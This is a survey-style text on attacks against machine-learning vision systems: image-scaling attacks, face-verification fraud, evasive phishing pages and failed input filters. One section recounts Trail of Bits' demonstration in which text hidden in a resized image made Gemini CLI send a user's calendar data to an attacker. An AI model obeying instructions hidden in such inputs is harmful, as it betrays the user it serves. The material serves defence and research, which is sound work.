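A **signed model** carries a digital signature, like the software in verified boot. The publisher creates the signature with a private key, and the server checks it. Under PyTorch's policy, operators should verify that a model file is authentic, but the policy doesn't specify a method. A signature is the usual one. The server has to check the signature before it reads anything else in the file, or a malicious configuration file like the one in Oligo's third finding could run first. A signature shows who published a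 model, but it doesn't make the model safe. It also doesn't help once an intruder controls the machine, because the intruder can switch off the check or alter the weights in memory.

**Restrictions on outgoing requests** can be set in the model server itself or in an external firewall. Using both is safer. TorchServe's own list of permitted addresses could be bypassed until version 0.11.0, but a firewall rule would still have blocked downloads from unapproved sites. With LMDeploy, a short list of permitted sites is impractical if customers may link to any picture on the public web. The operator can instead block the server's access to internal machines, use the stricter version of Amazon's metadata service, which rejects simple image requests, and give the server credentials for only the files it needs.

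## Images that change when they are resized

A securely configured model server still has to accept pictures, and it usually shrinks them before the model receives them. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker makes a large picture that shows a person one thing at full size but shows something else after software shrinks it. The model correctly describes the small picture it receives. Researchers introduced the attack in 2019 against image classifiers, and in 2025 a security firm used it to pass hidden instructions to Google's Gemini.

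### Which pixels the software reads

To shrink a picture from 1024×1024 pixels to 256×256, software replaces each block of 4×4 pixels with a single pixel. The common methods differ in how they set that pixel's value.

From each block of sixteen source pixels, nearest-neighbour scaling copies only the one closest to the sampling point, so it uses 65,536 of the 1,048,576 pixels, or 6.25%. Basic bilinear scaling averages the four nearest pixels, two in each direction, and gives the closer ones more weight. It uses at most 262,144 pixels, or 25%. The share can be lower because a pixel exactly on the sampling point gets all the weight. Area scaling averages all sixteen pixels equally.

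Suppose all sixteen pixels in a block are light grey, with a value of 200, and an attacker turns one of them black. If nearest-neighbour scaling reads that pixel, the new pixel is black too. Bilinear scaling gives 150 if the sampling point lies midway between four pixels and the black one is among them. Area scaling gives 187.5. To get a black result, an attacker has to change one pixel for nearest-neighbour scaling, four for bilinear and all sixteen for area scaling. A person looking at the large picture would barely notice the one-pixel change, because the other fifteen pixels in the block are still grey.

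Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give a general rule. Let β be the factor by which the picture shrinks in each direction, and let σ (the kernel width) be the number of source pixels per direction that the method combines. The share r of pixels that the method reads is then

$$r \le \left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2$$

An attacker can't change the width of the scaling kernel but can raise the scaling ratio by submitting a larger image. When a 2048×2048 image is reduced to 256×256, nearest-neighbour scaling uses only 1.6% of the original pixels, and bilinear scaling uses at most 6.25%.

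### A wolf inside a sheep

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, automated the attack. Given a large source picture S and a small target picture T, they look for the smallest change δ that makes S shrink to T:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|\delta\|_2^2 \qquad \text{with} \quad \|\operatorname{scale}(S+\delta)-T\|_\infty \le \tau$$

The attack uses a tolerance τ of 1% of the pixel range, or about 2.5 steps out of 255. Imaging libraries usually shrink the width first and then the height, and each new pixel is a fixed weighted sum of old ones. The attack therefore works backwards, one column or row at a time. It first builds an intermediate image that shrinks vertically to the target, then a full-size image that shrinks horizontally to the intermediate one.

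The formula doesn't include the model's weights or gradients, so the attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the output size. Since T can be an ordinary photograph of a wolf, even a model that resisted every adversarial example would label the resized image "wolf".

Xiao and colleagues found that the default scaling methods in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three frameworks for building neural networks, were all vulnerable. They then attacked image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud company) and Tencent without knowing how those services shrink pictures. Most standard classifiers take a square picture between 201 and 300 pixels wide, so the researchers tried those 100 sizes with two libraries and three scaling methods, for 600 combinations. Each test picture hid a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat, and each animal appeared under only one combination,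 so the returned label showed which settings the service used. This took 150 queries and a few minutes per service. Ilyas and colleagues' score-based attack typically needed far more queries for each picture.

Once the researchers knew the settings, they hid the same sheep in 935 photographs that contained nothing like a sheep. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one "sheep" or "goat" with the highest confidence. Azure tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began fixing it, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions.

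These rates show how fully an attacker can control what the model receives, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether people would notice the sheep. Bilinear scaling reads up to 42% of the pixels when it shrinks one of their 800×600 photographs to 224×224, which leaves an attacker little room to hide anything. When Quiring and colleagues showed attack pictures to 36 people, most of the pictures went unnoticed only once the scaling factor exceeded 5. An attacker can easily exceed that, since shrinking a 4000×3000 phone photograph to 224×224 takes a factor of at least 13.

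The attacker also has to know about any other processing, because cropping, blurring or rotating the picture before shrinking it will often spoil the attack. An attacker who knows the exact steps may be able to compensate.

### Scaling methods that resist the attack

Two programs that both use "bilinear" scaling can differ completely in how exposed they are to image-scaling attacks. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three imaging libraries and recorded the kernel widths.

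| Method | OpenCV and TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4β |
| Area | β | β |

Pillow widens the bilinear and bicubic kernels as the source picture gets larger, so neighbouring kernels overlap and nearly every source pixel affects the result. Quiring and colleagues could still make a picture shrink to the target with Pillow, but they had to change so much of it that study participants always spotted the hidden object. They then designed an adaptive attack for Pillow that could change two pixels per kernel freely and the others only slightly. It never worked against bilinear scaling, and against bicubic scaling it worked for one picture in 120, with obvious traces.

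Area scaling was also robust to adaptive attacks. The attacks always produced the target label, but typically changed about half the pixels in the source image. Letting the attacker pick the most suitable source for each target didn't improve the attacks enough to defeat area scaling.

Area scaling takes longer because it reads every pixel, and averaging them equally can blur details that the model needs. It also leaves faint traces of the hidden picture, which were too weak to produce the attacker's label but sometimes caused a different error. For operators who need the correct label, Quiring and colleagues designed a filter that replaces each pixel the scaler is about to read with the median of its surroundings, excluding other pixels that the scaler will read. In the grey block, the filter would return the black pixel to 200.

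With this filter, VGG-19 recovered the source picture's label for at least 99.6% of the attack pictures, and its label was unchanged for at least 98.9% of ordinary ones. An adaptive attacker had to change about 40% of the pixels around each sampling point before the attack began to succeed, and changing 20% already left clear traces. The filter's running time grows with the square of β, but in the tests the filter was still almost ten times faster than VGG-19. The filter works because the defender knows exactly which pixels the attacker must control, which is not the case with ordinary adversarial perturbations.

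A developer may be protected or exposed by accident. In *Machine Learning Attack Series*, Johann tested his own classifier, Husky AI, and found it safe because he had earlier replaced OpenCV's default resizing with Pillow for an unrelated reason. The choice of library alone doesn't determine whether a system is safe, however. Pillow 6.0, the version Quiring and colleagues examined, used nearest-neighbour scaling by default when a program called it directly.

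### Hidden instructions for Gemini

A vision-language model can read words in a picture, so an attacker can hide a written command in an image instead of another picture. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrates this on products in everyday use. The hidden text is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that the model should treat as data. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that models don't reliably separate instructions from data, using the example of a malicious email that Gemini retrieves for a user.

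In the version for bicubic scaling, the attack starts with a picture that has large dark areas. It brightens selected pixels there so that the background turns red after shrinking, while the letters stay black. Bicubic scaling computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of sixteen original pixels. When the sampling point lies midway between pixels, OpenCV gives the middle four a weight of about 35% each and the other twelve small, mostly negative weights that bring the total back to 100%. Changing only the middle four is therefore enough to alter the new pixel substantially, and legible text needs less precision than a convincing photograph.

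Trail of Bits identified each product's scaling method by submitting images of checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, which each method distorts differently. The firm also released Anamorpher, a free tool that creates the attack images.

The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line program for Gemini, connected to Zapier, a service that links a user's apps. After the user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, text hidden in it made Gemini send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The attack required the user to upload the attacker's picture and the attacker to know the scaling method. Gemini CLI also had to run Zapier's tools without asking for permission, and it gave the user no preview of the shrunken picture.

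The hidden text also reached the model through Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio (Google's site for developers) and Genspark, an AI assistant from another company. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original large picture instead of the resized one, so even a careful user would not have seen the text. Trail of Bits gives no success rates and describes a data theft in detail only for Gemini CLI, so its results show that the weakness was common but not how reliable the attack was.

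Trail of Bits reports no replies from the companies. According to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a second-hand news summary, Google acknowledged the findings but said they weren't a vulnerability in its default, secure configuration, because users had to override safety settings. The disagreement seems to be about whether to judge the risk by Google's defaults or Zapier's. Trail of Bits used Zapier's default configuration, which sets Gemini CLI to trust Zapier's tools and skip the confirmation. A user who followed Zapier's setup might never have noticed that they had turned the confirmation off. Google's answer also doesn't address the misleading display in Vertex AI Studio.

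A safe default also does little to help if an outsider can change the settings. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that Google had fixed a separate flaw in Gemini CLI that let an attacker load their own content as the tool's configuration. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10.

### What a check on an image file can settle

Input validation, the step that decides whether to accept an input, is sound for images only if it examines the pixels that the model will receive, after all decoding, cropping and resizing. If a filter scans the full-size upload for hidden text and the model server shrinks the image afterwards, the filter can miss an attack.

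Xiao and colleagues suggest that someone could also use image scaling to get banned pictures past a moderation service. The moderation model would receive a harmless small version, while visitors to the site would see the banned large one. The site would therefore have to check the version it publishes as well.

Ordinary checks can settle several questions about a file:

| Property | What can go wrong | Useful check |
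|---|---|---|
| Format | A file named .jpg contains another format and reaches a little-tested decoder | Identify the format from the contents and accept only a short list |
| Dimensions | A one-colour picture of 50,000×50,000 pixels fits in under ten megabytes but unpacks to 7.5 gigabytes | Read the stated size first and refuse large pictures before decoding |
| Transparency | Black text on a transparent background is visible on a white page but vanishes on a black one | Refuse transparency, or place every picture on the same background |
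| Repeated decoding | The filter and the model server decode one file differently, for instance because only one follows its rotation setting | Decode once and give both the same pixels |
| Source | An outsider sends pictures in place of the warehouse camera | Authenticate the sender and verify a signature on each picture |

If users can submit a web address instead of a file, the server also has to check where the address leads, which LMDeploy failed to do.

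None of these checks can establish whether a well-formed image is adversarial. The panda image that GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon could pass them all, since it could have the right format and size and come from a paying customer. A signature from the camera wouldn't help against an adversarial pattern printed on a shirt either, because the camera would record the pattern accurately and sign the image. To reject the panda image because the model would misclassify it, a check would have to identify what the picture shows, which is the model's own task.

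Scaling attacks are easier to look for, because the large and small pictures should resemble each other. Xiao and colleagues compared how often each grey level occurred in the two versions. An ordinary sheep picture scored 0.96, where 1 means identical, and the picture with the hidden wolf scored 0.50. This comparison might miss a short line of text, which alters few pixels, or a hidden picture with similar shading. *Decamouflage* (2020) proposes a more elaborate detection framework. Quiring and colleagues preferred to prevent the attack, because a system that detects an attack still has to deal with the rejected picture.

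### Smaller uploads, previews and confirmations

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploaded pictures instead of shrinking them. A strict limit would reject most phone photographs, and if an app shrinks them on the phone to fit, the attack can happen there. A looser limit still helps. For example, if a model takes 256×256 pixels and the server refuses anything above 512×512, nearest-neighbour scaling reads at least 25% of the pixels and bilinear scaling can read all of them. This makes it much harder to hide another picture in the upload.

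Trail of Bits recommends that products that must shrink images show the user the result, even in command-line tools. The preview has to use the same pixels that the model gets. If a web page sends the full-size image and lets the browser shrink it, the user may see something different, because the browser can use another scaling method. Someone also has to look at the previews, which rules them out for a camera that sends thousands of frames an hour.

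Even a perfect preview wouldn't stop a command written in plain view if the user didn't read the picture closely. Trail of Bits therefore considers the strongest defence to be requiring explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. In the calendar demonstration, Gemini CLI would have had to ask before sending the data. The drawback is that the assistant must interrupt the user before each sensitive action, and users who get many such requests may start approving them without reading.

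## Fraud against face verification and phishing-page detectors

Most of the attacks described so far were research experiments, but criminals have also beaten vision systems for money. Their recorded targets include software that checks whether a face belongs to an account holder and software that detects phishing pages, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. The recorded methods are much simpler than the gradient attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Security researchers disagree about whether this is because criminals don't use gradient attacks or because such attacks would go unnoticed.

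### False video in a Shanghai tax system

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In one case, two people in China got past the face check of a local government's tax system. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, they set up a shell company and used the tax system to send invoices to supposed clients. They began in 2018 and collected $77 million.

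The attackers used a virtual camera app to feed a video they had generated to the tax system's face-recognition service, according to PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the ATLAS record. When an app asks the phone's operating system for camera images, a virtual camera supplies frames from a video instead, so the service received a moving face with nobody in front of the lens. The service accepted the face as the victim's and let the attackers act in the victim's name.

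AVID classifies the case as an adversarial example, but the label fits poorly. The model received what looked like the victim's face and matched it to the victim, as its designers intended. The mistake was to assume that the pictures came from the phone's camera, so training the model to resist adversarial examples would probably not have stopped the attackers.

The $77 million figure is often repeated but uncertain. According to AVID, the pair collected that amount, while *Deepfake results in the theft of $77 million*, an online case summary, describes it as a cost to a government organisation. These claims differ because the face value of false invoices can far exceed both the sellers' profit and the lost tax. The summary attributes the report to a security team at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company. The databases seem to repeat one account, so their agreement on the number doesn't confirm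 it.

### Presentation and injection attacks

In a presentation attack, someone holds a false face in front of the camera, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a screen playing a video. In an injection attack, like the one on the tax system, someone feeds false video into the software behind the camera.

Liveness checks are meant to confirm that a real person is present. Some look for signs of a copy, such as the edge of a sheet of paper, a face with no depth, or the wavy interference pattern that often appears when a camera films a screen. Others require the user to blink or turn their head. Still others flash coloured light from the phone and check how the face reflects it.

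An injected video can avoid a check that looks for signs of paper or a screen because it involves neither. A random instruction, such as to turn left, can still expose a video recorded in advance, since the recorded face won't respond to it. Face-swap software gets around this by drawing the victim's face over the attacker's in real time as the attacker follows the instruction.

In December 2025, SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* reported that MITRE ATLAS had added a case in which a team at iProov, which sells face verification, used widely available face-swap tools and virtual camera software against the identity checks that banks run on new customers. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* explains that the team replaced the live feed in software. This allowed it to pass the liveness checks and complete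 verification under a false identity. The test was run by a company with a commercial interest in the result, so it shows that the method can work but not how often criminals succeed with it.

**Device attestation** checks the phone instead of the face. The verification server sends the phone a fresh random number. Security hardware in the phone signs the number together with a statement about the phone's software, and the server checks the signature. An attacker usually has to modify the operating system or the app to install a virtual camera, and the signed statement can reveal the change. The random number stops the attacker from reusing a statement signed before the change.

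| Check | Photo, mask or screen in front of the camera | Injected recording | Injected live face swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for signs of a copy | Often works | Finds no paper or screen | Finds no paper or screen |
| Random instructions | Stops a photo but not a person in a mask | Usually works | The attacker can follow them |
| Device attestation | No effect | Can reveal a modified phone | Can reveal a modified phone |

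Attestation is much harder to require on laptops, where many honest people use virtual cameras to blur the background in video calls. Some older phones lack the hardware for it, so a bank that requires attestation will turn away some customers.

### What a test certificate covers

Laboratories test presentation attacks under ISO/IEC 30107-3 and injection attacks under a European standard, CEN 18099. InsiderPH's *New EU benchmark targets AI threats to KYC systems* (2025) reports that iProov urges buyers to prefer vendors tested against the European standard. The advice is self-interested but sound, because a product can detect every photograph and mask and still accept an injected video.

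A presentation-attack test measures the share of attacks that the system accepts and the share of genuine people it rejects. Both are necessary because a system that rejected everyone would stop every attack. Laboratories also report each type of attack separately. If a system stopped all of 100 photographs but accepted all of 20 masks, its overall error rate of 17% would hide its failure to stop any of the masks.

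Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If q, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 2%, a laboratory that made 150 attempts would have about a 5% chance of seeing no successes. A criminal with photographs of 50 account holders, trying each once, would have a 64% chance of getting into at least one account. Limiting retries on a single account wouldn't stop this, so the operator also has to look for one person or device trying many accounts.

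### The printed glasses

In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University carried out the best-known laboratory attack on face recognition. They wore specially made glasses that made face-recognition systems mistake them for celebrities, as PortSwigger's *The behavior of machine learning systems can be manipulated* recounts. In this white-box attack, the researchers optimised the pattern on the frames over several photographs of the wearer and penalised unprintable colours, as Thys and colleagues later did for their cardboard patch.

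The glasses solve a harder problem than the tax fraudsters faced, because the wearer has to make a network identify them as someone else while keeping their own face and looking fairly normal to anyone nearby. A thief who has a picture of the account holder and can replace the camera feed doesn't need the network's weights or a mistake by the network. Glasses make more sense at a supervised entrance, where a guard would notice a mask and the attacker can't access the camera's software.

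PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes another exercise, in which MITRE's red team carried out a physical attack on a commercial face-identification service. The team tried to make the service return a particular wrong identity by combining adversarial methods with ordinary hacking steps, such as finding valid accounts. PortSwigger writes that demonstrators have used stickers and makeup against surveillance cameras. This is real use, though not for profit, and it doesn't show that the makeup worked.

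### One hundred phishing pages

A phishing page has to look like the page it imitates, so some security companies search for imitations by comparing screenshots. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe such a detector at a large company that they call Sigma:

1. Compare the new page with the genuine pages of well-known brands. If it is identical to one of them, treat it as harmless, although other checks may still examine it.
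2. Otherwise, find the brand that the page most resembles and compute a confidence score for the match.
3. If the score is high, treat the page as phishing. If it is low, treat it as harmless.
4. If the score falls in between, put the page in a queue for a human operator.

The last step avoids false alarms, but it also lets an attacker succeed by lowering a page's score just enough to avoid automatic blocking. Suppose Sigma blocked pages that scored above 0.90, and a blurred logo lowered a fake PayPal page from 0.95 to 0.85. The page would still be flagged as suspicious, but customers could open it until an operator reached it in the queue. The evasive pages that Sigma gave to Draganovic and colleagues all had scores in this middle range.

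Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for adversarial examples among phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector of this type. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) report in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* that the detector missed more than 9,000 phishing pages in one month. Two researchers inspected 100 evasive pages from July 2022 and noted what seemed to have made the detector miss them.

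| Feature of the page | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages had more than one of these features. Anyone with a basic image editor could produce most of the features. The researchers published the 100 screenshots, so others can check the labels.

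Yuan and colleagues couldn't confirm that the attackers meant to evade detection. A blurry logo may be a deliberate trick or a careless copy, and they point out that only the attacker could say which. Outsiders also can't rerun the company's detector with a sharp logo to see whether the blur caused the miss.

Laboratory tests make it plausible that changing the logo on a phishing page helps it evade detection. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) reports that removing the logo defeats detectors that identify a brand by its logo. In another of the paper's examples, Facebook's name appears in capitals and a different font. Adversarial changes also worked, and those made against one detector transferred to others. *I can't recognize (yet)*, by Yuan, Rado and colleagues, shows that an attacker can also leave the logo intact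 but delay its loading, so that the detector may take its screenshot before the logo appears.

### Getting past the customer

A phishing page that evades the detector still has to persuade someone to type in a password. The 2024 study by Yuan and colleagues tested this with 470 people. Half judged a mix of genuine pages and ordinary phishing pages, and the other half judged a mix of genuine pages and phishing pages that had evaded a detector. Participants spotted the evasive pages from real attacks more often than ordinary phishing pages, so at least some of the features that helped these pages evade the detector seem to have made them less likely to fool people.

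The researchers also made four kinds of altered page. Participants noticed added typos more often, but the other three changes, including a new background, left the pages about as convincing as ordinary phishing pages. These pages had evaded a detector that reads a page's code, so the result is about human perception, not machine vision. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, which probably made them more careful than usual.

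Draganovic and colleagues didn't tell their 126 participants that the study was about phishing. Some of Sigma's evasive pages deceived most participants, even IT experts, while others were easy to recognise. Most of the pages Sigma supplied were poorly made.

As with printed shirts, a small perturbation budget is the wrong limit for this attacker. Participants were more likely to notice an added typo than a replaced background, even though replacing the background changes far more pixels.

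### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues, whose group includes researchers at Meta and Norton, argue that the field has concentrated on an unusual kind of attacker. They reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% focused on computer vision and 80% ran experiments on standard benchmarks. Real models are usually part of a larger system that an outsider can't see. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese described Facebook's spam detection, whose first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries. Few posts reach the deep-learning models at the end, and the spammer may get no clear response to learn from.

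Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, says the main cost of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious shared trace, not the optimisation. He sees little reason to prioritise this method because criminals already have plenty of other ways past the detectors.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, had reached a similar view of attempts to hide military targets. Patches they computed with full knowledge of three detectors reduced detection to nearly zero in digital tests. They then fixed printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone, but the patches stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. They calculated that even a patch that hid the vehicle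 in 99% of video frames would let a detector find it every 3.3 seconds on average, assuming that errors in different frames were independent.

A second RAND experiment tested a gradient attack and crude tricks against software that identifies speakers. The software was right 82% of the time on clean recordings and 70% after the gradient attack, but only 32% after the researchers lowered the recordings' sampling rate. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the gradient attack because the researchers had designed it to fool a transcription program.

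A phishing page reaches the detector as a digital file whose pixels the attacker largely controls, so the main obstacle RAND identifies, the distance between the camera and the target, doesn't apply. If phishers don't use gradients, a better explanation is that blurring a logo takes less effort and works, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue.

More recent evidence mostly supports the sceptics. Wu (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, found that attacks tested directly on cloud services were less effective than published results suggest. Gannon (2025), in *Phishing Kits Uncovered*, reports that many evasion methods come built into the kits that phishers buy. According to Push Security's *Visual obfuscation*, some kits can vary a page's layout, logo, background and colours almost endlessly to avoid visual matching. None of these tricks requires gradients. Both accounts come from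 companies that sell protection, but they describe tools that criminals use. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to hide a network intrusion, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new data.

The main counterargument is that successful attacks leave little evidence to count. When a detector misses a person or passes a page as harmless, its log shows an ordinary result. Zhang and colleagues at RAND concede that defenders are at a disadvantage against attacks that hide objects, because these attacks are meant to go unnoticed.

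If the 100 phishing pages were a random sample of the month's 9,000 misses and none of them contained a gradient attack, the true share could still be as high as 3%, or about 270 pages a month. This estimate also assumes that the two researchers could have recognised a gradient attack from a screenshot.

Judging by the kits, evasion also seems to be getting cheaper. If criminals can buy software that produces endless varied pages, the purchase already covers much of the engineering that Berlin considers the expensive part. A kit maker could add an adversarial logo as an option, but would have little reason to while simpler changes keep working.

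Some of the disagreement comes from the word "gradients". An attacker can do without gradients by making random changes and keeping the best one, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out. *Attacks against machine learning* describes underground services that let criminals test malicious files against antivirus programs before releasing them. These examples concern malware, but someone who tested altered logos this way would be producing adversarial examples by trial and error, much as the query attacks on cloud services do.

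Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) states that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had faced adversarial attacks on their production systems in the previous three years. This report is weak evidence of crime, because researchers have often attacked such systems to demonstrate a weakness.

How much the uncertainty matters to a company depends on what an attack would cost it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), compare an ordinary model with one trained to resist attacks, which usually makes more mistakes on normal inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and r the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the resistant model errs on attacks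 only as often as on anything else. Leaving aside the cost of training, the largest loss of accuracy z worth accepting is then

$$z = \frac{r\,p\,A}{1-p+r\,p}$$

For a model with 95% accuracy, if 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same, the company should give up no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy to resist attacks. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build resistant models. They accept that the answer can change when an attack costs far more than an ordinary error, as with a fraudulent loan whose money has gone abroad. If an attack costs 100 times as much, the acceptable loss rises to 48 points. If only one input in 100,000 is an attack, it falls to about 0.1 points, even at that higher cost. The decision depends heavily on the share of inputs that are attacks, which a company can't measure if it doesn't notice the attacks that succeed.

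## Input filters that failed: the defences of ICLR 2018 and their successors

An input filter compresses, blurs or randomly alters each image before the model classifies it, or rejects images that look suspicious. Filters appeal to companies because the same filter can serve many models without any of them being retrained. From 2016 to 2018, researchers reported that simple filters stopped most adversarial examples. Many of them had tested their filters only against attackers who didn't know the filter was there, and the filters mostly failed against attacks designed to defeat them.

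### JPEG compression

JPEG, the usual format for photographs, saves space by discarding details that people hardly notice. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues describe the process in *Shield* (2018):

1. Separate the image's brightness from its colour.
2. Store the colour at a lower resolution, because the eye is less sensitive to it.
3. Cut the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describe each block as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad to very fine.
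4. Divide the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and round the result. The numbers are larger for fine patterns, so many of those round to zero.

Suppose a fine pattern is absent from the block, and the table's number for it is 40. If an attacker adds the pattern with a strength of 6, dividing by 40 gives 0.15, which rounds to zero, and the change disappears. If the attacker adds it with a strength of 25, the division gives 0.625, which rounds to one, and the software later restores the pattern with a strength of 40. Compression therefore removes small changes but can strengthen larger ones.

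Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, found a similar limit in practice. They used the single-step attack FGSM on ImageNet photographs and recorded the probability that a classifier assigned to its original label. The average was about 0.6 for clean images. Changing each pixel value by one step out of 255 lowered it below 0.15, and JPG compression then raised it to just over 0.4. After changes of 5 or 10 steps, compression made almost no difference.

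Das and colleagues compressed each image block at a randomly chosen quality and combined several models retrained on compressed images. They reported that their approaches eliminated up to 94% of black-box attacks and 98% of grey-box attacks. The grey-box attacker had the weights of an ordinary model but didn't know about the compression. Das and colleagues also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0, which stops as soon as the wrong label's score matches the highest score among the other labels, so a slight disturbance can undo the misclassification.

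### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used filters to detect attacks. They reasoned that simplifying an ordinary photograph shouldn't change the model's prediction much, whereas simplifying an adversarial example often would. One of their filters reduces the number of values a pixel can take. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1 and a depth of i bits, it computes

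$$g(x) = \frac{\operatorname{round}\big((2^i-1)\,x\big)}{2^i-1}$$

At four bits, the 256 possible values become 16, spaced 17 steps apart. A pixel of 100 becomes 102, and if an attacker changes it to 104, it still becomes 102. Another filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, and a third averages similar patches from across the image. The detector then works as follows:

1. Classify the original image and each filtered version.
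2. For each version, add up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original's. The total lies between 0 and 2.
3. Take the largest total, and reject the image if it exceeds a threshold.

If filtering changes a photograph's scores from 0.90 for "dog" and 0.10 for "cat" to 0.85 and 0.15, the sizes of the two changes add up to only 0.10. If it changes an adversarial example's scores from 0.95 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog" to 0.20 and 0.80, they add up to 1.50, which is above the ImageNet threshold of about 1.21.

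Xu and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged at most 5% of a set of clean images, then tested the detector on other images.

| Images | Successful attacks detected | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% |

These averages cover up to eleven attacks by people unaware of the detector. The detector did worst against FGSM, the crudest attack, finding only 21% of successful examples on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM's larger changes to the image survive the filters. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) had reported 87.5% detection on CIFAR-10 for the more refined Carlini–Wagner attacks.

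Xu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, modifying a method by Warren He and colleagues, who had beaten an earlier version of the detector every time. Against the new version, the modified attack succeeded on 68% of MNIST digits if the attacker accepted any wrong label and could change the digits without limit. With changes limited to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, success fell to 1%. But Xu and colleagues applied the limit by trimming the finished images, and an attacker who searched within the limit from the start would probably do better.

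*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) soon reported that existing attacks at stronger settings could get past the detector with little visible distortion.

### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten other detectors. Each faced an attacker who didn't know about it. Where further tests could still be informative, it also faced one who knew everything about it and one who knew how the defender had trained it but didn't have the trained version. Six detectors did much worse than their designers had claimed, even against the unaware attacker, and the fully informed attacker beat all ten.

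To fool a classifier and a separate detector together, Carlini and Wagner combined them into one imaginary classifier with an extra label, "adversarial". If Z is the classifier's highest logit and D is the detector's output, which is positive for a suspicious image, the extra label gets the logit

$$Z_{\text{adversarial}} = (D+1)\,Z$$

With Z = 8 and D = 0.5, the extra label scores 12, which is the highest score. With D = −0.25, it scores 6, and the ordinary label scores higher. The attacker can run the usual Carlini–Wagner attack on the combined classifier and target any incorrect ordinary label, so a successful attack both fools the classifier and avoids detection. This worked every time against one MNIST detector, with about 10% more distortion.

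Keeping the detector's weights secret helped little. In another test, the attacker trained a copy of the defended network on different images and made adversarial images to fool the copy. These adversarial images also fooled the real network 98% of the time, the same rate as for a network with no defence, and needed only 4% more distortion.

Another detector worked on MNIST because the digits have a black border whose pixels are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks change those pixels. An attacker can evade it by leaving the border unchanged. The detector was useless on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border.

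The hardest detector to beat ran the classifier 30 times, switching off random parts of it each time, and flagged images whose predictions varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the defence looked fairly strong because it still caught 60% of the examples. They then optimised each image against several fixed random versions of the network at once and reached 98% success. On CIFAR-10 this required about five times the usual distortion, but people still couldn't see it.

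### Obfuscated gradients

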